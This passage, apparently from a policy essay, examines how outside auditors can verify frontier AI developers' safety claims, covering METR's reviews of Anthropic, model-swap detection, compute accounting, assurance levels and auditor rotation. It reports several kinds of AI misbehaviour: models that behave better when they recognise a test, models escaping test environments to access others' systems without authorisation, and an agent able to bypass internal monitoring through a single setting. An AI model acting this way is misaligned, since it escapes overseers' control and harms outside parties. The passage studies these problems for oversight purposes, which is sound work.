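### The March 2026 review

METR's next review covered Anthropic's sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR published separate reviews of the February 11 version and a revised March 3 version. It advised readers to use the first review because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it.

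If METR had published only its review of the corrected version, readers would have learned less about how well Anthropic could judge its own models without help.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was more critical of the reasoning this time. It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also pointed to some mildly bad behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that they had missed more.

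METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence came from outside Anthropic's documents, but its strength depends on whether people would notice sabotage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and an 80% chance that a dangerous model would cause a visible incident within a few weeks. A few weeks without an incident would lower the 5% to about 1%. If a dangerous model had only a 20% chance of causing a visible incident, the same few weeks would lower the 5% only to about 4%. The second case seems closer to the truth for a model that quietly sabotages research inside the company, because the public would see none of it.

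The timing is also a problem if a review is meant to inform the decision to release a model, because here the model was released first and part of the evidence came from the release.

| Review | Main evidence METR received | Conclusion on the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data, written answers, staff interviews | Very low | The model might act on bad motives without writing them down |
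| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic's tests may miss bad behaviour |

In 2025 and again in March 2026, METR agreed with the company's conclusion but criticised how the company had reached it, and most of METR's findings are in those criticisms.

### The facts underneath the argument

METR's published criticisms suggest that it was willing to report what it found. It was limited mostly in what it could find. Reading a report closely can show that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence, but it usually can't show that the evidence is true.

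Suppose a risk report rests on 20 factual claims, such as that a test used the final version of the model, or that a monitor covered all the traffic it was supposed to. If each has an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 67% (0.98^20). A reviewer could raise that to 74% by directly confirming five of the claims, but could not raise it by improving the report's argument.

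The reviewer can do better by learning which statements the conclusion depends on. If it depends on only three of the 20, there is a 94% chance that all three are true, and the reviewer needs to check only those three. METR complained in 2025 that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Identifying that evidence would make a report easier to follow and help an auditor decide where to spend a limited budget for direct tests.

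Reviewers can learn more from interviews than from documents alone. Employees who answer the same question separately may contradict one another, and the reviewer can follow up on a vague answer. A false story is also harder to keep consistent in a live conversation than in a spreadsheet. But the value of an interview depends on how well the reviewer can check the answers. In Arizona, an official who noticed inconsistent signatures accepted an explanation from the man who had supplied the files.

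None of this suggests that Anthropic gave METR false information. According to METR's reviews, Anthropic handed over unredacted drafts, answered follow-up questions and changed its report in response to criticism. But METR would probably have seen much the same drafts and answers if some of Anthropic's factual claims had been wrong.

### Disclosed failures and false records

Mascellino points out that the accord's wording about models that hack other systems follows a series of disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

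These companies told the public that a control had failed. That is different from falsification, which would mean inventing a test result or stating that an environment was sealed off while knowing that it was not. Nothing in these disclosures resembles Rita Crundwell's 159 false invoices in Dixon.

But such lapses are still a problem for a reviewer who depends on documents. Suppose a developer's engineers wrongly believe that a test environment has no connection to the internet. They will write this in the risk report, repeat it in a questionnaire and confirm it in an interview. The three answers will agree, as a forger's papers would, because they share one source. Asking another employee would probably produce the same answer, but trying to open a web page from inside the environment might expose the mistake at once.

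If outside reviewers treat each failure a company discloses as evidence of dishonesty, developers will have a reason to look less hard for lapses or to keep quiet about them. A company that reports four incidents may have worse controls than one that reports none, or it may have searched its records more thoroughly. Reviewers can't tell which from the number of disclosures alone.

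## Checking AI safety documents against the systems they describe

A risk report can be consistent and well argued but untrue. The table lists five ways this can happen, each with a financial equivalent and a test that would expose it.

| What is wrong | Financial equivalent | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not run an evaluation as described | A cleaning company's bill for work that nobody did | Re-run the evaluation |
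| The developer tested a different model from the one it released | Phar-Mor's four well-stocked stores, which stood in for the other 296 | Compare the two models' answers statistically, or run the test on hardware that attests which model it used |
| A safeguard exists only on paper | A rule that two managers must approve each payment, which nobody follows | Send the live system requests that the safeguard should block |
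| The developer left out unfavourable results | Unpaid bills missing from the accounts | Sample the raw logs and count the runs |
| The developer has a system it has not disclosed | Rita Crundwell's secret bank account in Dixon | Account for all the computing power, and give staff a safe way to speak up |

All five can happen without anybody lying. An engineer may test last week's version by mistake, or switch off a filter to fix a fault and forget to switch it back on.

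Omissions are harder to find than false statements because the auditor has no entry to check. Financial auditors call this the problem of completeness. Brundage and colleagues use the same term and consider it one of the main obstacles to a highly reliable AI audit.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Meta's release of Llama 4 is an example of a developer testing one model and releasing another. LMArena, a public website, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models using the votes. On April 5, 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, which anybody could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which it attributed to an "experimental chat version" that ranked second.

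The downloadable version was different. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

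Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Despite its headline, the article acknowledges that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "experimental". LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and that it was updating its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

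Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on services that were still setting them up. When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

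Meta disclosed the mismatch, though in only three words, so this was not a forgery. The score also measured popularity rather than safety. But readers could not learn from the announcement how the downloadable model would have scored. LMArena could find out because Meta had released the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can test only what the company chooses to give them.

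Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release, and that LMArena let a few large developers withhold scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer that has also tested private variants there.

Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, even when every score was measured honestly. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

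### Re-running a random sample

To check whether a developer ran its evaluations as described, an auditor can run some of them again:

1. The developer gives the auditor a list of all its reported results and can't change it afterwards.
2. The auditor picks results at random and only then tells the developer which ones.
3. The developer provides the test questions, software, settings and exact version of the model.
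4. The auditor runs the tests where the developer can't watch or interfere.
5. The auditor compares the new scores with the reported ones, allowing for chance.

Suppose a safety document reports 200 results, of which four are false. If the false results are consistent with the rest, an auditor who only reads the document will find none of them. If the auditor re-runs 20 results, the chance that the sample misses all four is:

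180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 65%

So the auditor has about a 35% chance of finding at least one false result. Re-running 60 raises the chance to 76%, but the auditor would have to re-run 105, more than half, to reach 95%. These figures also assume that a re-run always exposes a false result. If it did so only half the time, re-running 60 would give about a 48% chance of finding one.

Re-running a test can miss a false result because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary. If a model completes 30% of 100 hacking tasks on average, two properly conducted runs could easily differ by 12 percentage points. An auditor who got 38% when the developer had reported 30% would therefore have little evidence that the report was false, though a score of 60% would be hard to explain by chance.

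A developer could therefore report every result as a few points better than it was without failing any single comparison. But if nearly all the re-runs gave worse results than the developer reported, chance would be an unlikely explanation, as with the one-sided pollution readings in Gujarat.

An auditor can reduce random variation in a model's answers by fixing the *seed*, a number that determines the model's random choices. This helps only if the auditor is running the same model. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's outputs, distinguishes checks that use a shared seed from those that compare the overall pattern of answers.

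If an evaluation's tasks were too easy or the model had too little time, an auditor who repeats it faithfully will get the same misleading score. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and methods, not just confirm the company's. Their second assurance level includes re-running a sample of evaluations. They expected that level to become practical in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

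### Comparing the audited model with the released one

Even a perfect re-run is evidence about the model customers use only if the auditor tested that same model. An auditor can check whether the two match by asking each the same questions many times and comparing the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an inexpensive way to do this.

They gave each model the start of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected about ten continuations of each, up to 50 *tokens* long (a token is a word or part of one). They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token. Then they calculated:

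distance = average similarity within model A's answers + average similarity within model B's answers − 2 × average similarity between A's and B's answers

Suppose two answers from the same model match at eight positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match at five. The distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 5 = 6. If A and B were the same model, an answer from each would also match at about eight positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

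To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is good evidence that the models differ.

In simulations, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It almost always detected swaps between unrelated models, but was less reliable when the models were closely related, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1.

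Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because the service may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly.

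The results for unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three companies that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers bought access directly from Google, and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that such checks support a suspicion that models were substituted but don't prove it. Because they tested resellers rather than developers, their results are not evidence that developers swap models after an audit.

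A developer that tried could probably beat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably detects a swap by a determined provider. The provider can send only some requests to the substitute model, which makes the swap harder to detect, or recognise the auditor's questions and answer those with the right model. An auditor could respond by asking ordinary-looking questions from ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times.

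*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that provide their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model customers use is the one described in the safety document. Six companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage outside testing.

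### Trying the safeguards and sampling the logs

The simplest way to check a safeguard is to try to get past it. Suppose a developer states that a filter blocks requests for help making nerve gas. The auditor sends such requests to the live product by every route customers use, because the filter may cover the company's own app but not the version it sells to other businesses. If the filter misses 5% of traffic at random, an auditor who sends 60 requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. But if the gap affects only one large customer's private version, the auditor will never find it without knowing that the version exists.

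*Raw logs* are the records a computer makes automatically during a test, including the time, the model version and every answer. They are more useful than a summary for finding missing results. The auditor might choose five days at random from the testing period and ask for every run on those days. If the logs contain nine runs of a cyberattack test and the safety document accounts for only two, the developer has to explain the other seven. There may be a good reason, such as a crash or a wrong setting, so the auditor should read the discarded runs as well as count them.

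Brundage and colleagues also suggest *pre-registration*, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This makes it harder to discount an unfavourable run afterwards.

The developer keeps the logs, so it could delete unfavorable runs before the auditor arrives. Engineers can make this harder by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody removes or changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain undetected unless the auditor had copied the latest code beforehand. This method also can't reveal a test run on a computer with no logging.

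### Accounting for computing power

*Compute accounting* is a way to look for models that the developer has not mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the principle. The auditor measures how much computing the developer's chips did and checks how much of it the declared work explains. If little is left unexplained, the developer can't have done anything large in secret on those chips.

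Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training | 4.1 million |
| Answering customers | 2.3 million |
| Idle | 0.5 million |
| Unexplained | 0.3 million |

If training a dangerous new model would take at least one million chip-hours, the developer did not train one there that month. But it could have spread the training over four months, or retrained an existing model to remove its safeguards, which might take only a few thousand chip-hours. The check resembles comparing the gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made, and it has a similar weakness if the developer has a second data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

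The declared uses also need checking, or the developer could hide one project by overstating the computing used by another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running parts of the declared work. It also notes that an honest declaration can understate the computing used, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, and an auditor who didn't know about the repeated calculations would find a third of the computing unexplained.

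*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes equipment that would produce a receipt for each job the chips run. Together, the receipts could account for the data centre's full capacity without revealing trade secrets. They could also show that a particular safeguard was running while the model served customers.

An electricity meter might also help auditors detect training runs. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, and the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a program tracking this rhythm detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods,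 but over a full day the program still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way.

These results come from simulated data centres, so the method still has to be shown to work in a real one. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to accept most of the developer's figures without verifying them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

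Some omissions leave few traces in the records but are widely known among staff. An auditor can independently choose staff from different departments and ask each one which models they have used and which tests they remember going badly. The auditor can then check whether the documents include those models and tests. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic included calls with staff, but mainly to clarify the company's report rather than to look for omissions.

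A whistleblower channel lets employees raise concerns without waiting to be asked. It should go to the auditor or another outsider, because employees may not trust a channel the company runs. For the strictest audits, Brundage and colleagues propose paying a bounty to anyone who reveals unaccounted-for computing power.

Such channels work better when more people know the secret. If 20 people know about a hidden training run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. Employees who own shares in the company may be less than 5% likely to report it, although a large enough bounty could outweigh their financial interest. Interviews and bounties will not reveal a mistake that nobody has noticed.

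### Hardware that attests to a result

A *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip can also sign a statement about what is running inside it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this to prove which model produced a test result:

1. The developer loads the model into the secure hardware, and the auditor loads the test questions and software.
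2. The hardware calculates a *hash* of each, a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs the result together with the hashes.
4. The developer and auditor publish the signed result in a public register.
5. Customers later check that the service they use runs on secure hardware and has the same model hash.

The auditor never sees the weights or shows the developer the questions. The last step would have helped with Llama 4, because the hash of the downloadable model would not have matched the hash beside the score of 1417. This step depends on the developer also serving customers from secure hardware.

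*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* rates secure hardware as the most robust defence against swapped models. But the hardware shifts some trust to the chip's manufacturer, and a result can be genuine even if the test was poor or the developer ran it 27 times and published the best score.

So far the trials have been small. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Brundage and colleagues report another trial, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. That trial covered only small systems not in commercial use. As of January 2026, the technique needed to become far more efficient before handling the largest models.

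### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor won't use all these tests in every audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), so that readers can tell how much checking an opinion is based on. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Main methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written representations | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to defeat safeguards; document review; a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
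| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Re-running some evaluations; comparing audited and released models; longer attempts to defeat safeguards; checking how staff really make decisions | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; the right to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; compute accounting; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
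| AAL-4, very high assurance | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Hardware attestation; several independent audit teams; surprise inspections; whistleblower bounties | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks and an AAL-2 audit at least several months, while the higher levels involve continuous work over years. The levels also differ in what they can detect:

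| Level | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
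| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Very sophisticated deception, such as sabotaged monitoring or collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch mistakes but are "less likely to be able to detect fraud". The second table suggests this warning applies much more strongly to AAL-1, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, so they could well catch a clumsy fraud in the part of the company they sample.

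An AAL-1 audit could expose one of the five problems at the start of this section, a safeguard that plainly doesn't work. Finding a test that wasn't run properly, a swapped model or discarded results generally requires AAL-2. Finding an undisclosed system requires AAL-3 if the system is large and AAL-4 if it is small, unless an employee reveals it.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. According to the paper, there had been early AAL-1 pilots by January 2026, and AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The White House accord of September 2026 does not specify a level, so an AAL-1 audit might satisfy it.

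METR's 2025 review fell between the two lower levels, because METR had some of an AAL-2 auditor's access but did not re-run Anthropic's evaluations.

A company can also refuse to show the auditor something. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if there is no good reason for the refusal.

### What is easier and harder than in finance

In some ways an AI auditor has an easier job than a financial auditor, because an AI auditor can repeat a test on a saved model, while a financial auditor can't replay last year's transactions. Many tests are cheap, and a computer can run thousands overnight, which leaves nobody time to prepare for the inspection. An auditor with the same model, software, settings and random seed can repeat a test almost exactly. Tests that depended on human experts trying to trick the model can be repeated much less exactly,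 and are more expensive to repeat.

The main disadvantage for an auditor of AI safety claims is the lack of an independent source like the bank that confirms a company's balance in a financial audit. An AI developer often holds the model, the test results and the logs, and it employs the witnesses. A company that rents it computers, or an electricity supplier, might confirm how much computing it did, but neither could confirm that a model refused to help build a weapon. Secure hardware is an attempt to provide the missing independent evidence.

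A developer may also change an AI system a week after documenting its safety, whereas a company's accounts for 2025 describe a year that is over. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within four days because it made the model too eager to agree with users. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

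Ristea and Mavroudis also studied a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. The configuration behind each name, even names with a fixed date, was not stable enough to tie an audit to one system. Some of the configuration changes may have been harmless, such as new serving software, but an outsider can't tell which.

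Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an accurate result may not describe how they behave in ordinary use.

Because AI systems change constantly, Brundage and colleagues would have each audit opinion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. But the industry has not agreed on what counts as a material change. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose a change or repeat the tests when one of three things happens: the system gains a new capability, its behaviour shifts measurably, or a component such as a safety filter changes.

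*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on auditing models for fairness, gives the example of Google's gemini-3.7-flash. Since October 8, 2026, that name has led to a different model, and nothing in its answers shows the change. The paper suggests testing whether a problem persists across a provider's successive models, because evidence of a persistent problem remains useful when the next model arrives. This would work for a bias that every version shares, but not for a safeguard that someone recently switched off.

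## Whether rotating AI auditors would help

Rotation mainly helps when auditors hold back what they find. AI auditors may have more reason to do so than accountants, because they have few possible clients and usually need a developer's permission to do the work. They would also be harder to replace than accountants.

### Why an AI auditor might go easy on a developer

Only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from each of three of them would lose a third of its income by offending one, and could look for a new client only among the other three.

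Unpaid evaluators also depend on developers, who decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. A listed company that dismisses its financial auditor has to hire another, but in most places an AI developer can stop inviting auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models.

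People also move between audit firms and developers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may soften a finding even if the audit firm has nothing to lose. Replacing the firm after three years would not remove that temptation, because the developer could still offer the evaluator a job.

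Nobody knows how often AI auditors soften their findings. METR's published reviews of Anthropic contain plenty of criticism, but they are poor evidence about evaluators whose contracts keep their findings private. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of evaluators working inside AI companies.

### What a new auditor would have to learn

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. For example, an agent could make its traffic bypass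 the monitoring entirely by changing a single setting.

This is encouraging for rotation, because a newcomer found a lot in three weeks. But METR said some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days because they had more questions and needed to fix limitations in their early drafts.

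If a new auditor needs six months to learn a developer's systems, it would spend a quarter of its term learning them under a rule that required a new firm every two years. With five-year terms, the share would fall to a tenth.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much auditors currently hold back. Suppose an auditor would report 80% of the problems it finds. Complete honesty would raise the chance of finding and reporting a problem by at most a quarter, so changing the auditor would do more harm than good if it reduced the chance of finding a problem by more than a fifth. If the old auditor would report only 40% and the new one 80%, the change would be worthwhile even if the chance of finding a problem fell by almost half.

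There may also be too few auditors to rotate. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees. A permanent audit team of 20 at each of the six companies would require 120 people, and two teams at each would require 240. The market is growing, and Anthropic has worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. But an evaluator that a developer helped to create may not be independent enough to audit that developer.

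Each change of auditor also lets more people see a developer's secrets. Over ten years, replacing a 20-person team every two years would give 100 people access to those secrets instead of 20, ignoring ordinary staff turnover. Because there are so few potential clients, the departing auditor's next client is likely to be a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they can take offsite and requiring cooling-off periods.

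A new auditor might still find nothing that the last one missed. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risks, which could produce a "monoculture". A new evaluator from the same circle would probably run the same tests and miss the same problems.

### A long engagement or several separate teams

At AAL-3, the third of four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists as subcontractors. This gives the auditor time to learn the company's systems and follow changes as they happen, but also time to grow close to the staff, which makes it harder to stay independent.

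AAL-4 adds several independently selected audit teams with "no shared dependencies". If one team has become too friendly with the developer or relies on a faulty tool, another might still catch what that team misses. This matters because AAL-3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are compatible, because a lead auditor could stay for years while other teams checked its work. AAL-4 gets its independence from having several teams at once. A developer that replaced its auditor every three years would still have only one team at a time, and it would lose the long engagement that AAL-3 calls for.

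Charnock and colleagues also favour a continuous presence, which avoids repeated onboarding and gaps between reviews. They acknowledge that working closely with a developer for years could threaten an evaluator's independence, and suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who are not embedded there periodically review the findings. They also mention that rotation can reduce familiarity and capture. Review by colleagues would disrupt the work less than rotation, but they work for the same organisation, which still wants to keep its access to the developer.

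### Cooling-off periods, income and payment

Brundage and colleagues rely mostly on safeguards other than rotation. They want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest. They also want lead auditors to own no shares directly in a company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they hold.

Strict cooling-off rules could exclude many of the people who best understand the technology. As a compromise, the paper suggests letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. This would help only if someone else led the audit in practice.

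Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client, and note that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the danger point. If an auditor earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies, each would provide 16.7%, above both limits. To keep each company's share to 10%, the auditor would have to earn at least 40% of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, although auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

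On payment, they argue that fees must never depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. At AAL-3, they would require somebody other than the developer to pay. They list several possibilities:

- insurers
- a pool of money run by a regulator
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- a levy on the whole industry
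- some combination of these

They recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well these options work, but they want progress by the end of 2026. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it might give too little attention to the worst cases.

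Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models. They have an interest in a larger market for audits, although some of these proposals would restrict their organisations.

Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in governing the fund. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to another.

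A voluntary fund would be quicker to create. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene its founding members and provide the initial money. That would make each auditor less dependent on one developer, but developers as a group could still stop paying.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main standard on evaluators' independence is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded the network and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

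Brundage and colleagues and a critic of the standard, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describe its main conditions:

- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Payment must not depend on the results.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
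- A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- The published evaluation must identify the evaluator, the scope and any limits on access or publication.

None of these conditions limits how long an evaluator may work with the same developer. One organisation that follows the standard, SecureBio, does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. This rule may help an evaluator that wants to report a problem more than a term limit would.

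Bak-Coleman objects that the employment question covers only current jobs. It misses someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures, so METR apparently did not hide the talks. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from wanting the job.

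Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not bar a competitor from controlling them. In November 2026 OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such ties would make rotation harder by reducing the number of firms that could take over an audit.

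The network has since asked for somewhat stricter conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called on developers to choose evaluators they do not own, govern or have other significant business with. It also asked each developer to embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree.

### Rotation in current laws and the White House accord

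No AI audit law, standard or bill appears to require rotation yet. Kalkar and colleagues summarize eight American laws and proposals on outside evaluation as of October 2026 and mention no term limits for auditors. Their summary could omit a clause in a long bill, but rotation is not a prominent part of the debate.

Illinois has the strictest law on the list. From 2028, large frontier developers there must have an annual audit by an outside auditor who is competent and "financially independent" of them. California has created an official designation for qualified evaluators, but doesn't require developers to hire one. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

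The White House accord is vaguer. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complained in November 2026 that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, and has no rules for conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. Because of these gaps, two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

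Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is correct about the accord's text. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, transparent methods and independent checks on audit quality, but not rotation. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor similarly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing poor work.

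### Five designs for a market of six developers

The table compares five arrangements for six developers and about four qualified audit firms. Entries marked † are inferred from financial, environmental or other audits. The rest are estimates based on the size of the AI market and the access auditors would need.

| Design | Discovery | Reporting | Cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the audit firm every few years | Uncertain: fresh eyes, but more mistakes in the first year† | Some gain†, limited because the firm still needs work from the other developers | High: each new firm must learn the systems | Worst over time, because every change adds a new group of insiders |
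| Replace only the lead individual | Little change† | Perhaps a small gain† | Low | One or a few extra people at each change |
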